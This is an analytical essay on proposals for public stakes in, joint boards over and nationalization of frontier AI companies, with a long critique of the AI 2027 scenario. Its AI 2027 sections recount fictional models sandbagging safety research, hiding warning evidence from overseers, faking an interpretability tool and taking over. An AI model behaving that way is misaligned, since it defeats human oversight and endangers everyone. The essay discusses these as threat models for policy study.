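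On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share, but none had agreed. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly to the general idea in June.

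Anthropic supports public ownership in principle but has not publicly offered any shares. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes investment accounts for every American, which the government could fund partly with equity in AI companies. Anthropic wants to start the accounts while unemployment is still near 5 per cent because they need time to grow. It lists sovereign wealth funds only among the responses to "unprecedented" unemployment, as Fortune (2026) noted. After the news about OpenAI, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the Trump administration had not discussed a stake (*Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*).

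Senator Bernie Sanders wants a compulsory public stake ten times as large as the one OpenAI offered. Altman told Sanders when they met in June that he couldn't support a 50 per cent stake but did want the public to own equity, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, would require every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half its stock. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, and the public would own half of those operations only.

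*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an independent commission that would vote the fund's shares and "block decisions that hurt the American people". The President would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves seats for experts in labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and limits any party to four seats. Companies would surrender shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, which seems to mean half of every class, including any founders' shares with extra votes. Half the votes would be enough to block most shareholder resolutions but just short of what is needed to pass one alone.

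David Sacks opposes government equity in general and called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Analysts told The Center Square that the plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill includes rules against moving offshore to escape the tax, but these can't stop new companies from starting abroad. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

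By early December 2026, no frontier AI company had given or sold the US government a stake. Trump was still saying in October that he might take shares, but the meeting of executives had not taken place, Congress had not passed a law, and the companies had not reached an agreement. An AI lobbyist had told Semafor in June that even the companies that praised the idea would make no real effort to carry it out.

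Several observers suspect that OpenAI offered the stake for its own protection. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets the 5 per cent as a hedge against Sanders's 50 per cent. Writing in Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman (2026) suggests more broadly in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. These motives are compatible with a sincere wish to share the gains, and the terms of a deal would matter more than the reasons for proposing it.

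### What a citizen would get

If the government received 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million residents, and would carry at most 5 per cent of the votes. The government would have to sell the whole stake to pay each resident $147 in cash. If it instead paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year, as Sanders proposes for his fund, each person would receive about $7.35 a year.

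Sanders's much larger fund would pay out 5 per cent of its $7 trillion each year, or $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 per person. The source of the cash is less clear. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects AI companies to pay no normal dividends "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year. After ten years its stake in each company would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent, so funding the payments this way would reduce the public's voting power.

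A tax could raise the same money as a government stake. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, wrote on social media, "JUST. TAX. THEM." The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits, which is a bit like owning a large stake without votes. If a company makes $100 billion before tax, the Treasury collects $21 billion, and a 5 per cent shareholder could receive at most $3.95 billion of the remainder. Raising the company's tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent would bring in another $4 billion.

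A stake does have one financial advantage over a profits tax. Share prices reflect expected future profits, so the public could gain from a company like OpenAI while it is still losing money. The public would also be worse off if share prices crashed. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses. This is true in that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on $1,000 a year would still lose income.

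A stake can also give its holder a say in how the company behaves. This influence is very small at 5 per cent and large at 50 per cent, but the commission would exercise it, not citizens. Voters who disliked the commission's decisions could only try to elect a different President and Senate, which is also how they influence a regulator.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

The main objection to a stake is that the government would gain financially when a company it regulates rises in value. Suppose the government owns that 5 per cent of a $1 trillion company, and its testers find that a new model might help people attack power grids. The results are ambiguous, and officials are considering delaying the model by six months. Investors expect the delay to cut the company's value by a tenth, so the government would lose $5 billion on paper.

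The officials don't lose this money personally. But the President may have promised voters a dividend, and if the shares are in individual accounts, millions of people will see their balances fall on the day of the announcement. The officials therefore have a reason to interpret the test results favorably or accept a shorter delay. They can do this without breaking a law or even noticing the pressure. If this happens a few times, the company learns that it can submit riskier models.

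Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, raised this conflict of interest in Quartz (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial incentive to help the companies grow. The government could also have a reason to burden their competitors. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce favouritism among the leading companies, but newcomers and the makers of free models would still compete against companies the state partly owned.

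One reply is that the government already has this conflict, since it collects much more from a profitable company through tax than it would through a 5 per cent stake, and nobody concludes that it can't regulate profitable companies. This is partly right, because a $42.6 billion holding is under 1 per cent of annual federal spending, and the Treasury would hardly notice if it shrank. But tax receipts from one company are hard to see, whereas a stake has a price that changes daily, and politicians will have taken credit for it. I expect the political pressure to be larger than the financial pressure with a 5 per cent stake, and both to be serious with a 50 per cent stake.

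The conflict can also start before the government owns anything, because officials could use their power over releases to obtain shares. News of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Semafor speculated that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step toward public equity. When a company offers shares while it waits for permission to release a product, outsiders can't easily tell whether the shares are a gift or a payment for that permission. The Commerce Department is in an especially awkward position because it imposed those export controls and also invests in companies. By July, the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 government investments worth $26.7 billion in total, and the department had made more than half of them.

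### Would an independent fund without votes help?

Supporters of a stake can reply that an independent fund should hold the shares, with no voting rights and no contact with regulators. This would stop officials from running the company through its board and keep the fund's managers from lobbying the people who test models. But the President and Congress would still want the fund to grow, and they appoint the regulators and set their budgets.

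The funds that people cite as models mostly avoid this conflict of interest through what they invest in. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, so it doesn't own the companies that Norwegian officials regulate. Alaska's fund gets its money from oil but spreads its investments widely. An American AI fund could likewise gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of other assets. That would reduce the conflict considerably, but the public would give up much of its gain if AI companies kept growing faster than everything else.

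Sanders's fund would be independent of the companies but active, since its purpose is to use its votes. Its commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, so they would face the conflict themselves whenever a dangerous model looked profitable. But seven commissioners with half the votes, including a safety expert, could expose a bad decision that a regulator had missed. Taking away their votes would remove that check and leave a fund that does little that a tax couldn't.

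Non-voting shares can also change how a company behaves. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US Treasury bought mostly non-voting shares in 707 banks and other lenders for about $205 billion. Duchin and Sosyura, in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), compared banks that the government approved for this money with banks that applied and did not get it. The approved banks shifted towards riskier loans and securities. Their regulatory capital ratios made them look safer, but their risk of default rose.

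A likely explanation is that the rescued banks expected the government to save them again. An AI company with a public stake might expect the same, especially if millions of voters held its shares. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, although a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. The comparison is limited because the banks were in trouble and received cash, while OpenAI would be giving shares away.

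### Turning the companies into public agencies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue for full public ownership of the companies if they fail. They say that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, that the best ones are similar, and that Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. Investors may therefore decide that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money, even though many people find their products useful.

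If that happens, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both companies. Public laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water and electricity. Pay would follow civil service scales, with no generous exit deals for executives or investors. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more open, carry no advertising and use only properly licensed training data. They also want the laboratories to stop pursuing AGI and to avoid the waste of rival companies training similar models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

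The proposal is more attractive than the 5 per cent stake in that the public would get control along with the financial risk. But the condition may never be met, since Anthropic's annualised revenue is already in the tens of billions of dollars. Revenue isn't profit, and either company could still run out of money. Even then, its lenders or a richer technology company could take over its staff and models, and the government would have to outbid them or pass a law to stop them.

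Staffing is a harder problem. If models lose their value within months, as Schneier and Sanders say, the government would mostly be buying the staff's ability to build the next one. Researchers facing a large pay cut could leave for the remaining private companies. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would, and they may be right that others would stay for the mission, but the public could still end up with ageing models and expensive data centres. The cost would be large in any case. Congress currently oversees about $200 billion of research and development, less than half of what Anthropic alone may have committed to compute in under a year.

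Public ownership might also make safety rules harder to enforce. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared how well public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States obeyed federal environmental law. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely to break clean-air rules, and when they did, they were 20 per cent less likely to pay a fine. The study suggests that regulators find it harder to punish another part of government, whose fines come out of public money. It is weak evidence about a 5 per cent government stake in an AI laboratory, because it covered wholly public organisations in very different industries.

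Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to keep the new agencies accountable. Congress can hold hearings and cut budgets, but the President would normally appoint the people who ran the laboratories. A President who wanted a model without restrictions on surveillance would no longer face a company that could refuse to supply it. The laboratories could keep some independence if the agencies hired outside contractors to run them, as the Energy Department does for most of its national laboratories. A contractor can object to an order or resign, but the department can replace it when the agreement ends.

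## The joint committee of executives and officials in AI 2027

A government can share control of an AI company without owning it by putting officials on a board beside the company's executives. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed published story of how this could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They started from the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the result and began again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people before publishing the story in April 2025.

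AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next one, so progress accelerates. In October 2027 a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using it, and its members end up with a superintelligence that obeys them.

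The group wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. Lifland agreed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that humanity has to get lucky several times for that ending to work. He also said that the group tried to make the broad points, including government involvement, as likely as possible, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. The committee is therefore best read as one illustration of a broader prediction that officials will become deeply involved in the leading company.

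### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027*, a story by the non-profit AI Futures Project, has a title that suggests more confidence about timing than the group had. Since November 2025, a note on the story's website has explained that 2027 was the group's single most likely year for AGI. The group's median estimates were somewhat later.

In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its next update, the project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's speed. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared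 with March 2027 for a similar milestone in the story.

AI 2027 predicted that China's leaders would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026. That prediction seems to have failed, as the AI Futures Project has seen no sign of a merger. This matters because fear of China drives most of the committee's decisions. In the story, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain when the committee votes, partly because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. The AI Futures Project puts the real gap at about seven months, and a company with that lead could stop for three months and still be ahead.

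### How the board forms

In 2026 the Defense Department hires OpenBrain under an ordinary contract for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027 the company shows officials its latest model, Agent-2, because the executive branch might find out about the model anyway and is almost the only body that could stop the company. A staffer gives the President a memo with options that go as far as full nationalization. His advisers, leaders of the technology industry, warn that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable. He decides only to add security requirements to the contract. China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

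The government keeps tightening the contract. From May it requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles. So do some people who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. These measures protect the company's secrets but also remove some of the people most likely to warn Congress or the public.

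OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. In September these tests show that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that work badly. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about this and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. The executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times.

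The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House worries that Agent-4 may be out of control, that OpenBrain may use its power for aims that differ from the country's, and that voters are losing their jobs. It expands the contract to create the Oversight Committee, on which several officials sit alongside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest intensely. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has the oversight it needed.

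The White House and the company set up the committee by amending a contract they already have, without involving Congress or the courts. The White House gains a say over the AI, and the executives keep their jobs. This is probably the most believable part of the story, because it needs no new law and gives everyone involved a reason to agree.

The staff protest is harder to believe. In June, losing every human researcher would slow OpenBrain's research by only half, and by September the humans can barely follow the work. Employees whom AI has mostly replaced have little leverage over their employer, let alone over the President. The White House might still fear more leaks, or want to keep people who can explain what Agent-4 is doing.

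OpenBrain's leaders are also more cooperative than some real executives. They never seriously refuse the President, whereas Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms and then sued. A White House that wanted a joint board with a company like Anthropic would probably face a longer and more public fight.

### The 6–4 votes

The committee first has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be hostile. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: give Agent-4 more safety training and monitor it more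 closely, while work continues at almost full speed. A summary of AI 2027 points out that the decision-makers stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending. The leaked memo, the evidence and the Chinese threat are the same in both, so the future of humanity depends on how two of the ten members vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the public is just as angry in the race ending. The choice of members therefore matters a great deal. If the White House had replaced the chief executive, the vote could have been a tie.

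After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and ensures that this evidence never appears. It also builds a fake tool for inspecting its own reasoning. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and officials almost always give it.

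In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has kept its formal authority but lost its real authority. This didn't require any member to betray the others. Executives and officials can watch each other closely and still make the same mistake if they all get their information from one AI system.

The vote to slow down leads to better information. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share, forcing them to communicate in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which makes its safety team five times larger and less prone to groupthink. The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4 and question each one about its past work. The copies can't agree on a story, and their contradictions persuade OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read.

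### How OpenBrain absorbs its rivals

OpenBrain loses its lead through caution, because Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster. To make up for this, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. The United States has about 70 per cent, but the 20 per cent outside OpenBrain is in small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to gather and secure.

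The Act probably wouldn't allow this if the rivals resisted, since it no longer lets officials requisition property. In the story, the rivals' CEOs agree to support a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for the compute, though they could have held out for enormous sums. The CEOs and much of their staff then join OpenBrain. The CEOs want to keep their power, and they have less faith in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does.

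The deal therefore depends more on the chief executives' consent than on the law. AI 2027 doesn't discuss the rivals' shareholders, who would give up very valuable chips for a token sum while their chief executives received seats on the committee. Some of those shareholders would surely sue, even if the companies didn't.

This merger happens only in the slowdown ending. In the race ending, OpenBrain stays ahead without its rivals' chips, so the President doesn't need to take them. The more cautious vote therefore gives one project more power. Caution wouldn't always have this effect, but it does here because DeepCent is so close behind that OpenBrain would lose its lead if it lost a few months.

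### The board's rules

After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the President. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe power as balanced between the two groups, although these ranges would allow either group to outnumber the other by two to one.

The members soon realise that an AI that reliably follows orders will give enormous power to whoever commands it. OpenBrain's Spec is vague about who that is but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could train the AIs to have secret loyalties, so that the AIs served the group while appearing to obey the company and the government.

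Nobody tries it. Some of the people who could do it have scruples. Others worry that their allies would back out and betray them, or that the AIs would. It would also be hard to hide a secret loyalty in a model whose reasoning the safety team can read. The most ambitious members decide to wait for a better opportunity, and in the meantime the committee agrees on some rules:

- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee.
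- Orders from project leaders override orders from other people in the project, and orders that the committee formally approves override those of any single leader.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all use of the models, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants. Consumer data is exempt, but consumers can't use the most powerful models anyway.

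The rule about future AIs blocks an obvious way to seize power. Without it, a chief executive whom the AIs had to obey could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. The open logs stop members from getting superhuman help with a plot against their colleagues, though members can still plot in private without AI.

Both rules depend on the AIs being honest. By February 2028 OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of a newer model, Safer-3, at 75 times human speed. People can't read that many logs, so the committee members would have to rely on their AI assistants to check them. If someone has corrupted the models, those assistants may be corrupt too.

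AI 2027 also doesn't specify how many votes the committee needs to change the Spec. If "full" sign-off means everyone must agree, each member has a veto, and the existing chain of command is very hard to alter. If a majority is enough, six members out of ten could rewrite the Spec over the objections of the other four.

The President has more power than the other members because he oversees the whole project. When Safer-3 outlines three strategies towards China, he consults his advisers and the committee, then makes the choice himself. He picks "We win, they lose", which risks nuclear war, over making a deal or doing nothing.

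The members avoid the hardest questions about their own position. They discuss whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests, whether "everyone" includes people outside the United States, and whether they need safeguards against the committee itself. They leave most of this unresolved because other matters seem more pressing.

### The 2028 election

The presidential election gives the committee's members a good reason to seek Safer-3's advice in secret, since it could be the best campaign adviser in the world and they don't all support the same candidate. The open logs prevent this, so the members have to negotiate.

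Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, because this would help the public as well as the government. Others point out that rival candidates could make the same argument. In the end, the committee gives both major parties equal access to Safer-3. Some members do this out of idealism. The members also face an implicit threat that someone will blow the whistle if the committee favours one side, and they expect Congress, the courts and the public would react badly.

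Members can use the logs to discover cheating, but exposing it is only a threat if someone outside the committee can act on the information. Outsiders can still do so in March 2028. They would be much less able to if the AIs already controlled the police and the army on the committee's behalf.

Equal access to AI also covers less than it first appears to. Smaller parties don't get it, and although both main candidates can use AI to write speeches, only the Vice President, the government's candidate, can take credit for what AI has done in government. The Vice President is far behind in March but leads by five points in September. In between, the government slows the arms build-up and signs a popular treaty with China that its AI negotiated. It also releases a superhuman model to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve people's attitudes to AI. Presidents' parties normally have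 some advantage of this kind, but here a superintelligence adds to it.

By September the President's side is well represented on the committee, and the opposition candidate has few backers there. Enough members still vote to keep the election fair, so some probably vote against their own side's interests, though the rules don't require them to.

At town hall meetings, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand the technology. His opponent asks for more information and argues that Congress should control the AIs, not an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow when events are moving so fast. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins the election easily.

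He has a point about some decisions, since Congress couldn't respond to a cyberattack within an hour. But it wouldn't need to act that quickly to decide who sits on the committee, how long they serve, or whose orders the AIs should follow. His description also leaves out the company chiefs, who have huge sums at stake, and the President.

### Surrender or lasting rule

A very small group still controls the AIs after the election, but at first life is good for most people. Poverty and many diseases disappear, and everyone can get advice from a superintelligence, although it won't answer honestly on certain topics.

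Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think the committee can hold this much power indefinitely without subverting democracy. They expect people to use cheap, capable AI to find out who really runs the country and then demand the power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use its AIs to end democracy. It could try to avoid the choice by giving the public only AIs that hide the truth, but Kokotajlo and colleagues count that as subverting democracy too.

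Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible. The committee might give up power because some members want it spread more widely. If others plotted against democracy, these members could warn the press or Congress, which would probably demand control of the AIs. Congress would be helpless if all the AIs opposed it, but AI 2027 argues that a divided committee couldn't use them for just one side. Once the conflict was public, more members might rather give up some power than defend the less democratic position.

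Control could then pass to Congress, where more people would be likely to care about outsiders. If some members tried to keep control, others could delay them until voters had a say at the next election.

One reason to expect the committee to hold on to power is that some powerful people are ambitious and have no moral objection to seizing it. They could purge or outvote their opponents, or win them over with small concessions. Others may have done something illegal on their way up and fear that a superintelligent investigator would expose it if they lost control. The AI would also make a takeover unusually easy. It could find a plan with very little risk of failure, perhaps a non-violent one, or shift public opinion until voters always agreed with the committee.

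Kokotajlo and colleagues think the main struggle would probably happen in 2028, because the AI could already predict all this. By 2030 the committee's members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did.

The hopeful case relies heavily on the claim that a divided committee can't turn the AIs against its opponents. Whether that holds depends on how many votes an order needs. If every member has to agree, one objector can keep the AIs neutral. But if a majority is enough, six of the ten members could use the AIs against the other four, and against Congress, without breaking the committee's rules. Disagreement would then protect outsiders only if the more democratic side had enough votes.

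The group seems to take this danger seriously. A footnote to the race ending uses C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for people who can shape all later generations as they like. It applies the term to the hostile AIs in the race ending and to the members of the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

### A forecast, not a recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues say repeatedly that neither ending is a plan. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings. They describe the slowdown ending as a guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and decent people winning power struggles. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a safer version with a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic.

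The AI Futures Project's own recommendations, published in July 2026, are almost the opposite of merging six American projects into one. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In *LessDoom*, a response published the day after AI 2027, Sergey predicted that most readers would ignore the disclaimers. He argued that if one choice leads to abundance and the other to extinction, people will take the first as advice. He also complained that neither ending shows the main risk of an American slowdown, that China might win. This criticism seems fair, because although OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown ending, it gets its rivals' chips almost at once and pulls ahead again. A third ending in which those rivals refused to cooperate would be a harder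 test of the committee's decision.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that the merger reads like an OpenAI business plan, because the government shuts down the leading company's competitors and gives their staff and hardware to that company. A commenter, S.K., replies that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety and that the story would still make sense if OpenBrain were some other company. The accusation of bias is weak, but the executives of any leading company would gain a great deal from such a merger, so officials should be wary when those executives tell them how close China is.

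SE Gyges also argues that Kokotajlo and colleagues bury the most important part of the story. Gyges thinks that if a company might be about to take over the world, that should be the main message, but online readers have to open collapsed sections to find much of the discussion. S.K. notes that two sections cover it. The main text does mention that some committee members dream of taking over, but the argument that the committee can't stay powerful and harmless for long is in a collapsed section. Readers who skip that section see a mostly fair election followed by years of prosperity.

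Vice President JD Vance was one of those readers. When an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The fictional committee members who vote to continue have the same worry.

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that one American company will dominate and expects several to remain at the frontier. In the story, the President ends the competition easily because OpenBrain is clearly ahead. When AI 2027 came out, Sergey counted four companies at roughly the same level. If that were still true when a President wanted to merge them, he would have no obvious company to give the chips to, and each chief executive could refuse to join unless given the top job.

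## Merging rival companies into one national project

To merge competing AI companies into one national project, a government has to combine their chips, staff and models and stop anyone from developing AI outside the project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first full forecast of such a merger in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

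Aschenbrenner expected US officials to pay little attention until something frightened them, such as an AI that could hack critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies. Around 2026 or 2027, they would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Between late 2026 and 2028, the companies would merge, more or less "voluntarily", Congress would put trillions of dollars into chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government was more likely than outright nationalization. Dubach nevertheless calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That seems fair, because the companies would no longer be able to refuse the government, even if they kept their shareholders.

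Some of this has happened. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho (2025) recount in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* Anthropic's Mythos was roughly the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the White House intervened within weeks. But officials controlled access to the models of separate companies, and by December 2026 those companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Trump had ruled out nationalization.

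The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true, but one reason for a merger has weakened. Berg and Ho calculate that a project as large relative to the economy as the Apollo programme would spend about $244 billion a year. Anthropic alone may have agreed to buy compute worth twice that much, presumably over several years. Companies that can raise such sums privately don't need Congress to pay for their chips, so officials have less to offer them in return for merging.

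### Nationalization in two bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026. It would direct the Energy Department to study nationalizing AI companies, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

The phrase "potential nationalization", which The Cairo Review quotes from Blackburn's draft, had already appeared in *S. 2938* (2025), a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced six months earlier. Blackburn probably took it from them, since her draft sets up an evaluation programme with the same name as the one in their bill, and Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) notes that she used proposals from colleagues in both parties.

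The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, would have officials examine nationalization as one option for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The Energy Secretary would send Congress a recommendation on federal oversight within 360 days, but the wording wouldn't let anyone take over a company. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, welcomes the wording in its piece *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously.

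Another part of Blackburn's draft would change more in practice by requiring companies to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy a model.

### How several companies become one

The clearest gain of a merger is pooled compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, and bring future models forward by about a year. They warn that a much larger training run needs test runs first, which take time however many chips a project owns. In AI 2027, the President moves the rivals' chips to the leading company. A slower method is to place a large advance order for the next generation of chips, since other buyers have already claimed the current one.

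Clearing the staff could take longer. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked each of them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Today the standard government check on one person can take months or years. Checking Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would be manageable, but many good AI researchers are foreign citizens or have family abroad, and some secure sites would exclude them. Researchers who were admitted would work in windowless rooms without their phones and might need permission to travel, and some would surely prefer to leave.

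The government would then have to stop those who left from starting again elsewhere. It could license only one project, or arrange for chipmakers to sell their best chips only to that project. Chip controls work only while frontier training needs a huge number of chips in one place. If better algorithms let a small company train a comparable model on older chips, officials would need to watch many more data centres.

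Choosing a leader is probably the hardest step, since several chief executives would want the job. The government could leave the choice to the companies. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited about two dozen executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to expect deep, lasting cuts in military spending. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), dozens of American defence firms had become five within a couple of decades.

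Perry didn't have to order any mergers, because the defence companies depended on one customer and could see that it would soon buy less. AI companies have many other customers, so a similar warning would worry them less. The government also limited how far the defence companies could merge. In 1998 it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, partly to keep suppliers competing.

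### A centralised American project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has already merged the companies and considers how to make the resulting project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should merge them.

Her most unusual proposal is to let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. A worried researcher would ask a designated contact to stop the run. The contact would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer one. The board would have the final say. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly. The President could also order an immediate halt.

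The board would consist of civilian experts, and an act of Congress would give it binding authority. Her main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three people from one party. That body can only make recommendations, whereas hers could block a model at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run
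- after that run, before further training refines the model
- before the project's own staff start using the model
- whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or compute

At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board would need a supermajority to let the team continue. If a five-member board needed four votes, any two members could block a model. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced AI, so her rules would probably delay AGI.

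Most of the other features help information reach people who can act on it. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. An urgent warning would go straight to the President and the board through a system like the one American intelligence agencies use, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case before a panel. Internal auditors would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. An office independent of the developers would track Chinese progress, so that the developers couldn't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The project would also develop ways to verify a treaty and set limits on how far AI could speed up its own research.

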